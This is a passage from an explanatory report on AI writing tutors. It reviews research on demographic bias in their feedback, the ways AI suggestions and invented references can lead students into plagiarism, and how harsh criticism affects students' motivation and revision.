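Few teachers would type a student's race into a chatbot, but many students' names appear on their essays. Tan, Phalen and Demszky therefore repeated the test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of descriptions. When the name was associated with Black students, the feedback used more of the words from the Black students' list. When the name was not male or not White, the feedback also used slightly more of the words typical of feedback to students with learning disabilities or low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the descriptions.

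The teachers in Harber and colleagues' experiment also knew only the student's name. An AI tutor that is given only a name may therefore treat students more evenly than some teachers do, although nobody has compared them directly.

Research on other kinds of advice suggests why names have weaker effects. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million questions about health, salaries and the law to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that the user was Black or White with a name, an explicit description, earlier conversations or African American English.

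The researchers measured how each signal of a user's race changed the answers to a set of questions. With names, the pattern of changes was almost identical for Black and White users, with a correlation of about 0.99. With explicit descriptions, the correlation was about 0.89, so the models treated the two groups more differently. Which group got better answers sometimes depended on the signal. On legal questions, for example, GPT-5.2 gave more positive answers to Black users with some signals and to White users with others.

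If the same is true of essay feedback, a test that uses names will miss much of the bias, and a test that uses explicit descriptions may show a kind of bias that students rarely meet. Neither test would reliably show how a tutor responds to the way a student writes.

### A benchmark for gender bias

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested whether gender affected the feedback of six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 600 student essays that contained words such as "he", "mother" or "cowboy", and varied gender both in the instructions and in the words of the essays. They first released the work in November 2025.

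In the first experiment, the researchers changed male words to female ones in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300, using a list of 192 word pairs. In the second, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

The researchers compared the feedback by meaning rather than by counting words. Another model turned each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. If we think of each list as an arrow, the distance between two texts is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows, so identical texts have a distance of 0.

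The researchers measured the average distance between two groups of feedback, then mixed the groups at random 5,000 times, measuring the distance each time. If the real groups were further apart than the random ones, the change of gender had probably affected the feedback. The table gives the results as effect sizes.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John or Emily in the instructions |
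|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models, while the opposite change had no clear effect. Three of the models also gave different feedback depending on the writer's gender stated in the instructions.

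These numbers show that the feedback changed, but a change isn't always a bias. One essay was about wanting to become a "Seagoing Cowboy", and the altered version was about "Seagoing Cowgirls". Fair feedback on the second essay would also mention cowgirls, which alone would make it differ from the feedback on the first. That can't be the whole explanation, since it should apply equally when female words are swapped for male ones, but perhaps the male words were more central to their essays. Similarly, feedback that greets "Emily" will differ a little from feedback that greets "John", even if the advice is the same.

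To see what had changed, the researchers read examples and analysed samples of 50 texts from two of the models. Feedback to girls was more personal and enthusiastic, as in *Marked Pedagogies*. It also seemed to contain more orders, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while feedback to boys contained more suggestions with "could". The evidence for this second finding is weak, though. GPT-4o mini's rate of phrases that leave the choice to the student was 28 for boys and 27.1 for girls. The rate was lowest, at 25.5, for Alex, whose gender was not given, so if a lower rate is a sign of bias, the bias was strongest against Alex.

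The finding about enthusiasm is the more convincing one because two teams reached it using different essays and methods. But both teams based it on models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families or older, so it may not hold for newer models.

### Do current models do the same?

All four models tested in *Marked Pedagogies* are old. The study left out the newest models of summer 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8, as Sparks (2026) notes in the Education Week article *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with current models.

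Tan, Phalen and Demszky doubt that larger models will solve the problem, and cite research that found stereotyped associations across several generations of models. The gender benchmark gives some reason for optimism, since stating the writer's gender didn't affect the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro or either DeepSeek model. But other descriptions of the writer can still affect a model's output even if one doesn't.

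The closest test of newer tutors covers mathematics and science. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 mini, tutor a simulated student. They kept the student's instructions the same but changed what they told the tutor about the student's gender, family income, immigration background or first language. They then compared conversations about the same question, scoring the gap between groups from 0 (neither group did better overall) to 1 (one group did better whenever there was a difference). They treated 0.10 as the smallest gap that matters in practice.

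The largest gaps were in physics. Telling the model whether English was the student's first language produced an average gap of 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 70B. In chemistry and physics, all five tutors also varied in how often their corrections had a suitable tone, neither discouraging nor falsely reassuring. Special training in tutoring did not solve the problem, and it roughly doubled one model's gap for first language in mathematics, from 0.07 to 0.14.

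These averages leave out direction, so they don't show which students got the worse tutoring. Random variation would also push them above zero, especially for GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested on fewer questions because of the cost. The study is still a good reason to check how essay tutors treat English learners, which few people have done. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes research on fairness between first languages as limited even for essay scoring, a much older use of AI.

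A repeat of *Marked Pedagogies* would also need more assignments. When the researchers analysed the community service and Mars essays separately, the top words for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38%, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. The overlap was 63% to 72% for descriptions of achievement, motivation and learning needs. Comments about young leaders, for instance, fit an essay about community service better than one about Mars. *Marked Pedagogies* also tested only one description at a time, so its results don't show what feedback a Black girl with a learning disability would get.

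The study's main limitation is that no student read any of this feedback. The models gave different advice, and it seems reasonable to expect students who receive less criticism to improve less, but we can't tell from word counts how much less.

### When is it good teaching to treat students differently?

Good teachers treat students differently too. An English learner may want more help with verbs, and a student who has stopped trying may need encouragement first. In an article for The Learning Agency, Tan, Phalen and Demszky write that adapting to students may be better than ignoring their differences. But they argue that a teacher knows the student and decides case by case, while a model treats all students with the same label the same way.

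A label such as "English learner" is also a poor source of information about a student's writing. The model can detect problems with verbs from the essay itself, and the label is no reason to look for them in an essay that has none. The same applies to labels about achievement, because a low-achieving student can write a good essay.

Almousa and colleagues studied a university writing teacher whose feedback adapted to the work itself. Praise made up 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts, 38% on revised drafts and 85% on final ones. Comments about what the assignment required fell from 29% to 17% and then to about 7%. The teacher presumably saw little point in asking for big changes once an essay was finished.

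The teacher also adapted comments to students' grades. About 30% of the comments to students with lower grades explained what the assignment required, compared with 18% for those with higher grades, but the share of comments about mistakes was nearly the same, at 14% and 13%. So this teacher gave weaker students more explanation of the task, while the models in *Marked Pedagogies* gave supposed low achievers more corrections. This was only one teacher, and others may well correct weaker students more.

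Race and gender are harder to defend as reasons for giving students different comments. A student may want to write about her culture, but a teacher would normally learn this from the student or her draft. Suggesting it to every Hispanic student, including those writing about an unrelated topic such as Mars, stereotypes them even if the suggestion is friendly.

### Does it help to withhold the student's profile?

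The simplest remedy is to tell the tutor nothing about the student. *Marked Pedagogies* partly tests this, because the researchers also knew the real characteristics of the students who wrote the essays. Those characteristics had some effect on the feedback, but the effect of the descriptions was often about ten times as large. Withholding the description would therefore remove most of this bias, but not all of it.

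Teachers may find it difficult to withhold personal information about students from an AI tutor. Schools increasingly connect AI tools to learning platforms that store students' grades, language status and special needs, and a teacher may not know which of these details reach the model. A general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have learned even more from the student.

Writing also reveals clues about the writer's demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another study in which nine models could detect demographic identity from résumés without names. A student's essay about their weekend probably reveals more about their identity than a résumé does.

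A writing tutor may also treat dialect as an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on text in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. All six preferred to continue the text in standard American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred a continuation in standard English.

A teacher might want standard English in a formal essay, but if a student quotes her brother in a story, "correcting" his dialect makes the story worse. Removing her name and race from the instructions wouldn't prevent this, because the model responds to the dialect in the sentence. Telling the tutor to leave dialect alone might help more. In one study, though, instructions changed the models' preference less than adjusting their internal activity did, and teachers can't make that adjustment.

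Withholding the profile leaves students with the model's default feedback, which also has problems. In the table above, words typical of feedback to low achievers made up 10.6% of the feedback when the model knew nothing about the student, closer to the 13.0% for low achievers than to the 6.4% for high achievers. Mei Tan described this default to The Hechinger Report as rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Newer models seem to have the same default, since the ones that Tan, Nam and colleagues compared with teachers had no student profiles and their feedback focused mostly on mechanical fixes.

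One could tell the tutor that every student exceeds the standards, since that description reduced the disapproving words by 40%. But nobody has tested whether this would help a struggling student, and it might produce advice she can't use.

It may be better to describe the work instead of the student. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she gives it her rubric and goals for particular skills. She might write that a student usually produces one to three sentences and should aim for four or five. She would never use motivation to judge how well a student writes, because it can change with the topic. Leon's teacher could write that he is learning to connect his conclusions to his main claim.

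She could also test the tutor by submitting his paragraph with two different descriptions of him. She would have to submit it several times with each description, because the comments will vary somewhat even when the description stays the same.

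## How suggestions can lead to plagiarism

A student who asks an AI tutor only for feedback can still end up with plagiarism in her essay. She may hand in the model's wording as her own, or the model may repeat wording from someone else's text. It may also give her a reference that doesn't exist, or help her disguise text she has copied. Researchers have hardly measured any of this in feedback on students' drafts, so most available figures come from other uses of chatbots.

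### Plagiarism, unauthorised help and close paraphrase

The University of Oxford's *Plagiarism* defines plagiarism as "presenting work or ideas from another source as your own" without full acknowledgement. The definition covers AI-generated material unless the university has authorised AI for that assessment, for example because of a student's disability. City University of Hong Kong's *Academic Honesty* counts even unintentional failures to acknowledge a source as plagiarism.

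Unauthorised help is help that an assignment's rules forbid. If a student's brother writes her conclusion, she has probably broken the rules even if she thanks him in a footnote. The University of Oxford calls unauthorised collaboration "collusion" and counts it as a form of plagiarism. Distinguishing unauthorised help from plagiarism is still useful, because acknowledging a source usually prevents plagiarism but does not make forbidden help acceptable.

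Close paraphrase, which the writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard calls patchwriting, keeps the ideas of a source and changes some of its words and syntax. The blog essay *Forging a Middle Path* (2026) explains that Howard considers it a fairly minor and misunderstood error that teachers shouldn't penalise. Leeds University Union's *What is Plagiarism and Academic Misconduct?* is stricter, telling students that a text with changed words is still someone else's work.

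This is harder to apply when the source is a chatbot. A chatbot has no authorship to steal, which is one reason to doubt that copying from it is plagiarism. *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, a Stanford Law School publication, concludes that handing in a largely AI-written paper isn't always plagiarism but may still breach academic integrity. The wording is also usually new, so a teacher has no original to compare it with. And because the chatbot's suggestions are based on the student's draft, they may express her own idea in better words.

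The chatbot's sentence may also come from a human author whom neither the student nor the teacher can identify. According to the Stanford publication, disclosing AI use is unlikely to satisfy people whose ideas the model copied. Teachers will often find it easier to decide whether the help was allowed than whether the result is plagiarism.

### From "add evidence" to a finished sentence

Suppose a tutor tells Leon that his argument for a later start needs evidence. This is good advice, and it leaves all the work to him. He asks what kind of evidence, and the tutor suggests research on attendance. He doesn't know of any, so he asks for an example. The tutor writes, "Studies show that later start times improve attendance and grades," and he pastes it in. His teacher likes sources, so he asks the tutor for one and adds the reference without looking it up.

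Leon never decides to cheat, but each request follows naturally from the last, taking him from feedback to an idea, then to suggested text, and finally to a source that may not exist. Chatbots make this easy because, as Tao and colleagues note, commercial assistants typically list their suggestions and then offer to apply all of them.

*NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) recorded college students writing essays with ChatGPT. One student wrote three paragraphs alone and then asked ChatGPT to elaborate. ChatGPT proposed another idea, the student typed "Show it to me", and the text ChatGPT generated replaced the original draft.

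Human tutors can also end up writing for students. According to *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, university writing centres responded to concerns about plagiarism and ownership with methods that keep the student in charge of the writing, and some AI tools now withhold text that students could copy.

### Suggested text handed in as the student's own

Jelson and colleagues recorded how much AI text students paste when they can use a chatbot however they like. In the study, 77 students wrote about automation in an editor with a built-in chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5. The software logged every keystroke and paste.

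For each student, the researchers calculated the percentage of words in the finished essay that the student typed, and the student's percentage of the editing, meaning all the words added or deleted along the way. For example, a student who types 300 words, deletes them and pastes in 300 from ChatGPT has typed 0% of the finished essay but done 600/900, or 67%, of the editing.

The researchers then sorted the students into four groups.

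| Group | Students | Typed share of finished essay | Share of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead authors | 37 | 98% | 95% |
| Collaborators | 15 | 53% | 62% |
| Drafters | 11 | 9% | 64% |
| Vibe writers | 14 | 1% | 6% |

The vibe writers pasted in nearly everything. The drafters are more relevant to AI tutors, because many of them wrote their own text, asked ChatGPT to rewrite it, and submitted its version. A teacher who saw only the finished essays would have trouble telling the two groups apart, although the drafters had done much more of the work.

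Almost half of the students were lead authors, and 26 of those had no pasted AI text in their essays. But the software couldn't detect sentences that students retyped from the chat window, so it counted those words as the students' own.

The researchers allowed this, so none of it was misconduct. They asked the students to treat the essay as a graded assignment, but no real grade depended on it, which may have made pasting more tempting. The study measured pasting from a general chatbot. There seem to be no comparable figures for tools that only comment, although Fan and colleagues saw some pasting with such tools too.

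Students' own accounts of how they use AI are also ambiguous. Before their experiment, Tao and colleagues asked 129 students whether they had used AI to draft their proposals, and 59 said yes. Only eight of those 59 said they had used it to generate some or all of the text, while 39 had used it to "improve the writing", which could mean anything from reading a comment to pasting in a new version.

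### What text overlap can show

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how much AI suggestions influence writing even when people don't copy them outright. They recruited 54 people through an online platform and excluded seven for using outside tools, which left 47. Each person read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks: judging a character's decision and rewriting the last scene from another character's point of view.

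Everyone saw an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks. The suggestion for the judgment was a complete paragraph that answered the question, while the one for the scene was only an outline.

The simplest of the four measures is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If a tutor suggests "Later start times improve attendance" and Leon writes "Attendance improves when school starts later," the two sentences share "later" and "attendance" out of nine distinct words. Their similarity is 2/9, or 0.22, even though they mean nearly the same thing. The other three measures compare structure, meaning, and positive or negative sentiment.

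Two people writing about the same story will share some words even without copying, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had never seen it.

| Similarity to the suggestion | Paragraph, not seen | Paragraph, seen | Outline, not seen | Outline, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
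| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

People who saw the complete paragraph wrote texts that were closer to it in words, structure and sentiment. The outline had a clear effect only on sentiment. This suggests that finished text influences writers more than an outline does, but the tasks also differed, which could explain the result instead.

These averages are little help in judging any one writer. Among people who had not seen the paragraph, word similarity had a standard deviation of 0.023, almost as large as the 0.024 difference between the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in seven of these people would score above the average for those who had seen it. A teacher who treated a high score as proof of copying would therefore accuse many innocent students.

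A low score doesn't prove that a writer took nothing, either, because someone can take a whole argument from a chatbot while using very few of its words. The outline barely changed anyone's wording, yet 22 of those who saw it said they had used it, compared with 15 of those who saw the paragraph. Most of those who used a suggestion said it gave them direction.

Misconduct depends on the rules, and these writers had permission to use the suggestions, so even proof of copying would not show misconduct. Welzel and Vincent call the overlap "adoption" and think it becomes a concern if writers don't realise how much the AI has shaped their text, if the task is meant to draw out their own reasoning, or if the text misrepresents their views. The four measures can't detect any of these conditions. Also, the participants were online workers answering questions about a story, not students revising a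 draft.

### Wording the model repeats from someone else

In studies of general text generation, language models have sometimes reproduced passages from their training text word for word. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens when a model comments on a student's draft, so it remains an unconfirmed risk for AI tutors. The studies by Jelson and by Welzel couldn't have detected it because they compared students' essays only with the chatbot's text, not with sources the chatbot might have copied.

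Copying is probably rare in comments. A remark about the gap between Leon's first and last sentences has to be about his paragraph, so the model has little to copy. The risk should be higher when a student asks for a whole paragraph on a well-known topic. Very short matches don't prove copying, because many people have written that later start times improve attendance.

If it does happen, the student can't acknowledge an author she doesn't know about. She may still have plagiarised under City University of Hong Kong's definition, which includes unintentional failures to acknowledge sources.

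### Invented and unchecked references

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that adding invented references without checking them is indistinguishable from falsification, which the professional bodies IEEE and ACM treat as scientific misconduct. An invented reference isn't plagiarism in the strict sense, since there is no author to copy from.

In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) distinguish three kinds of faulty reference: works that don't exist, real works cited with the wrong authors or date, and real works that don't support the claim. Leon could look up his reference, find a real study of teenagers' sleep, and not notice that it never measured grades.

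#### How often models invent them

In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper cites a 2026 study of 13 models that found rates from 14% to 95%.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked for each reference in three databases. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 48.8% for its predecessor. In a further check, 8 of 75 references classed as invented were real, so the true rates are probably about a tenth lower. Most of these models were small, so the results are a poor guide to the best current chatbots, especially those that search the web.

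Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 replies included any. This suggests that the risky moment for Leon is his last request, when he asks for a source. However, Naser counted only formal citations, so a sentence like the one Leon pasted in, which begins "Studies show" and names no study, would not have been included.

None of this research involved comments on drafts, and no one seems to have measured how often AI tutors invent references. Tao and colleagues planted the fictitious references in their experiment, but the students' reasons show how to catch them. Of the 14 who noticed a factual problem, some tried to verify the theory or its source, some knew enough about learning to see that it was wrong, and others were unsure and held off until they could read more. A student who is new to a subject can still try to verify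 a theory or its source, or hold off until they have read more.

#### Checking them

Chatbots can help check references. Ali and Elawady took 100 references from student dissertations and planted 10 that didn't exist and 10 with corrupted details. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 10 non-existent references, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught nine, missing one whose title resembled a real publication. Both caught only some of the corrupted details. The test didn't include real works that don't support the claim they're cited for, and Ali and Elawady don't report how many good references the chatbots wrongly flagged.

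Because the researchers planted the errors, their test doesn't show how common invented references are in students' work. But professional academics do miss them. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026) confirmed 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a leading computing education conference, up from three the year before. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of the papers.

### Rewriting to avoid detection

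Unlike AI detectors such as Pangram, plagiarism checkers look for wording that matches other texts. A chatbot can rewrite an essay to get past either kind of software, but rewording doesn't change where the ideas came from, so the student still has to credit their source.

In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an analysis of 574,740 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. The researchers found examples of students asking Claude to rewrite texts to avoid plagiarism detection, according to The Hechinger Report. The requests included marketing and business assignments, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*.

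The reports give examples but no count, so they show that this happens but not how often. Students wanted answers with little back-and-forth in 47% of conversations, but this is not a rate of cheating, since many of those requests may have been legitimate. Computer science students were also overrepresented in the sample, making up 38.6% of users but 5.4% of American students. No one seems to have measured such rewriting in tools built for feedback.

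Honest students also have a reason to disguise their writing. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites research in which AI detectors often misclassified the work of non-native English speakers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Teaching with Writing in an Age of AI* warns that such errors can lead to wrongful accusations. A student who wrote her entire essay herself might therefore ask a chatbot to make it look more human, and end up adding AI text to it.

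Showing students how much their writing overlaps with AI text could also encourage them to disguise the overlap. Welzel and Vincent built an editor with bars that rose as a draft became more similar to the AI text the writer had consulted, and tried it with four university students. One said the editor helped them stay mindful of their AI use, but also described trying to make the bars go "down, down". The easiest way to lower the bars is to swap a few words, which is patchwriting.

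### The same suggestion under different rules

Ansari reviewed 55 policy documents, mostly from universities. Of these, 24 permit AI within limits, 14 leave the decision to staff, and only four prohibit it by default. Nearly half of the documents are British, and Ansari coded them alone with help from a language model, so the counts are not representative of universities in general.

The rules differ most on the kind of help an AI tutor gives. Carleton College's *Plagiarism and Artificial Intelligence* describes a spectrum from spell-checking, which very few instructors mind, to writing whole essays, which most consider plagiarism. Feedback and suggested text fall in between.

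Suppose Leon is now at university and a chatbot suggests that he support his argument with research on attendance. He finds a study, describes it in his own words, cites it, and doesn't mention the chatbot.

- At Kent State University this would probably be fine. According to CUNY Pressbooks' *A Student’s Guide to Avoiding Plagiarism in the AI Era*, students there may use AI to refine ideas, find sources, outline and check grammar, but may not paste generated text into assignments as if it were their own.
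- At City University of Hong Kong it could be plagiarism. The definition there includes submitting ideas from an AI tool as one's own, even in assignments that allow AI.

A student who pastes in the chatbot's sentence breaks Kent State's rule. At Oxford, doing this would count as plagiarism unless the student had authorisation to use AI in that assessment.

Even accepting a chatbot's corrections may break a university's rules. *Commercial Generative AI Is a Good Idea for Teaching Writing!* (MacArthur, 2026), a chapter that argues against its own title, quotes the conduct code at the University of California, Davis, which covers "any work … generated by software or artificial intelligence". Read literally, those words could include a sentence that a chatbot has corrected, although Kent State would allow such a correction. Yet the University of California gives all its students access to Microsoft's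 chatbot, Copilot.

Ansari finds limited evidence that many students don't complete the AI-use declarations their universities require. A declaration also has to be specific to be useful. A student who read one comment and a student who accepted forty rewritten sentences could both truthfully write "I used AI for feedback."

### Learning from a model text

Strict rules against using AI text can seem to forbid learning to write from examples, which is an old and respectable method. Benjamin Franklin describes in his autobiography how he took notes on essays in *The Spectator*, set the notes aside for a few days, tried to rebuild the essays from them, and compared the results with the originals. Adults in the experiments by Lira and colleagues also wrote better cover letters after seeing an AI-revised example.

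One student in Jelson and colleagues' study did something similar by asking ChatGPT for a complete essay, using it only as a reference, and writing a different one without pasting anything in. Some universities would still call that unauthorised help. As a way of learning, it is closer to Franklin's exercise than to vibe writing, because the student still had to write the essay.

Whether imitation is plagiarism depends on what the student hands in. Franklin wasn't submitting his versions for a grade, and a student can imitate a chatbot's paragraph as closely as she likes in a practice exercise that everyone knows is an imitation. Howard's leniency towards patchwriting makes sense for students who stay too close to a model because they are still learning, but less sense when a chatbot has done the patchwriting for them.

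Leon could learn from the chatbot's sentence how to bring research into an argument, but he would still have to find and read a real study to use in his own paragraph.

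## What harsh criticism does to motivation and revision

Harsh criticism from an AI tutor may make a student ignore the tutor or abandon the draft, whereas dependence, stereotyped advice and plagiarism mostly affect students who act on what the tutor tells them. Rashkin and colleagues list overly harsh feedback among the risks, but researchers have rarely tested it with AI, so much of the evidence comes from studies of human critics.

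### Four kinds of harshness

A comment can seem harsh because it gives a low verdict, has a hostile tone, arrives with too many others, or doesn't suggest how to improve. A fair comment on Leon's paragraph might be "Your first sentence says school should start later, but your last says only that sleep is important. Try ending on start times." Each row of the table shows a version of that comment that is harsh in a different way.

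| What makes it harsh | The comment |
|---|---|
| Low verdict | "2 out of 5. Your first sentence says school should start later, but your last says only that sleep is important. Try ending on start times." |
| Hostile tone | "Did you forget your own argument? You start with school hours and wander off to sleep. End on start times, as anyone paying attention would." |
| Too many comments | "'Way better' is too casual. The buses are off topic. One cousin is weak evidence. 'Some people' is vague. Your last sentence doesn't match your first. Vary your sentences. Add a counterargument." |
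| No way forward | "The ending doesn't work." |

The low verdict may be accurate, and a tutor that hid it would be overpraising. The hostile comment gives the same advice as the fair one, so the tutor could drop the insult without withholding anything useful. Every point in the long list is defensible, but Leon might fix minor wording like "way better" and run out of patience before he reaches the ending. The comment "The ending doesn't work" isn't rude, but he learns from it only that he has failed.

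### How criticism can lower effort

Feedback improves performance less reliably than psychologists assumed for much of the twentieth century. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, covers 607 comparisons, most of them between people who received feedback on a task and people who did not. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 SD on average but worsened it in more than a third of the comparisons, which is more than chance can explain.

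Kluger and DeNisi report in *Feedback Interventions*, a shorter article on the same research, that telling people they had failed and telling them they had succeeded had similar effects on average. So a negative verdict doesn't by itself explain why feedback backfires.

One explanation is that feedback changes what people attend to. People compare their performance with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only some gaps at a time. Feedback can direct students' attention to the task ("Does my last sentence match my first?") or to themselves ("Am I bad at this?"). Thinking about themselves uses up attention they need for writing and stirs up feelings that interfere with it. Consistent with this, feedback was less effective when it included praise or destructive criticism than when it included neither. Feedback also worked better when people had a clear goal, presumably because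 the goal kept their attention on the task.

Criticism can also weaken a student's self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a particular task. The psychologist Bernard Weiner proposed that people's motivation depends on how they explain success and failure. Leon has a reason to try again if he thinks his ending failed because he rushed it, but not if he thinks it failed because he can't write. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) uses Weiner's theory to interpret writers' reactions to harsh reviews. It also cites research in which criticism did more damage to the motivation of writers who already doubted their ability.

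Students who lose trust in the critic may keep their confidence and dismiss the criticism. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2013) describes how a student who suspects a teacher of indifference, dislike or bias can read critical comments as proof of it, ignore them, learn less, and trust the next comments even less. A teacher can't tell from an unrevised draft whether the student has lost confidence in herself or trust in the feedback, and the two problems need different responses.

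### High standards and assurance

In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave undergraduates detailed and largely negative comments from a White reviewer on an essay they had written. For Black students, adding general praise, as many teachers do to soften criticism, worked no better than criticism alone, but a message that combined high standards with assurance that the student could meet them did help.

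Both parts of that message, the high standards and the assurance that students can do better, seem to be necessary. Yeager and colleagues describe two further experiments in which the reviewer gave only one part, and neither part alone improved the motivation of Black students. High standards alone leave a student worrying about failing to meet them, and "you can do better" may suggest that the critic expects mediocre work at best.

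Those experiments measured how motivated undergraduates said they were. Yeager and colleagues then tried the full message on seventh-graders, whose own teacher wrote critical comments on their essays and let them choose whether to revise. Some got a note saying the comments were there to give them feedback. Others got a note from the teacher saying "I have high standards and I know you can meet them." Among Black students, 17% revised after the first note and 71% after the second, according to the Perception Institute's *#SolutionsMonday*. In a second experiment, the message also improved the final drafts.

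This is some of the best evidence in this area because it is based on whether students actually revised. But the benefits were generally smaller for White students and largest for Black students who mistrusted school. The note seems to work by removing suspicion, so it may do little for students who had none.

A company could easily add a sentence to an AI tutor's comments assuring students that they can do better, but students may not believe it. Carnegie Mellon University offers teachers a version based on the 1999 experiments, which includes the words "I wouldn't go to the trouble of giving you this feedback" and says the student is capable of more. Commenting takes a chatbot no effort, and a student who sees the same assurance on every draft will soon realize that everyone gets it. A teacher who has read the draft can give that assurance more credibly, even if the AI tutor wrote the comments.

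### A positive summary after a harsh review

In the most direct test of harsh AI feedback, Yang and colleagues asked 137 adults (average age about 30) to write a 250-word cover letter for a job in social media. A few days later, each participant received a critical review of their letter and then revised the letter.

GPT-4 wrote the reviews. It normally phrases things as positively as it can, so the researchers told it to be a strict reviewer and use a harsh tone. Students are therefore unlikely to meet this tone by accident, though they could easily ask a chatbot to be brutal. One review called a letter "excessively informal" and said that mentioning two biology degrees showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of the job's nature".

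The researchers varied two things independently, which gave them four groups. About half of the reviews ended with a 50-word summary, also written by GPT-4, that put the criticism in a positive light. GPT-4 described the letter with the biology degrees as "a promising foundation". The researchers also told writers that their letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5, but they assigned these scores at random, regardless of the letters' quality.

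| | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback felt (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Fairness of the feedback (1–7) | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Feeling free to make one's own choices (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Feeling capable (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Writers' own rating of their revision (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Two independent raters' score for the revision (4–20) | 13.1 | 13.3 |

The summary improved every measure in the table that writers judged for themselves, but raters saw no clear improvement in the letters, and writers who got the summary did not change more of their text. Kluger and DeNisi criticised an influential 1956 review for treating the fact that people like feedback as evidence that it improves their performance, and these results show why that is a mistake.

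Yang and colleagues conclude that the summary made writers more accepting of the criticism. Writers who saw it thought the feedback and the reviewer were fairer. But the summary made no clear difference when the researchers asked whether the feedback had influenced the revision and whether the writer had applied it.

#### The effect of a low score

The low score made the feedback feel less positive than the high one did (3.8 against 4.9), but it made people revise more. On a scale where 1 means that two letters use the same words in the same proportions, the average similarity between the revised letter and the original was 0.81 after a low score and 0.87 after a high one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This fits Kluger and DeNisi's idea that people work to close the gap between their performance and a standard, since a score of 2 implies a bigger gap than a score of 4.

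But more revision did not produce clearly better letters. The raters gave them an average of 13.4 after a low score and 13.0 after a high one, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest combining low scores with positive summaries when a reviewer wants someone to revise substantially. That seems premature for students, because the only demonstrated effect of the low score was more rewriting, and a score lower than the work deserves would also mislead the student.

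#### What the writers said about it

One writer "felt attacked by the person who replied to my letter" and made only a few changes. Another "completely ignored the rudest parts" but still added some of the details requested in the review. Others were grateful and tried to follow every suggestion.

The researchers sorted all 137 explanations by the main reason people gave for their changes. Thirty-eight were about whether the feedback was fair and constructive, 13 were about emotions, and only five were about tone. People don't always know why they make a change, and tone may have influenced what they considered fair. Still, most seem to have judged harsh comments largely on their merits.

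#### What the experiment couldn't detect

Confidence fell in all four groups, but every group received a harsh review, so any criticism might have had the same effect. A fifth group given the same advice in a neutral tone would have shown how much of the drop came from the harshness.

The experiment also couldn't show whether harsh feedback makes people give up. The researchers paid the participants and required a revised letter of at least 280 words, whereas Leon can stop revising whenever he wants.

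The summary was kinder than the review and turned faults into next steps, such as highlighting specific achievements. Writers may have liked the tone, the advice, or both, so it is also unclear which part helped.

### Disrespectful and disorganised comments

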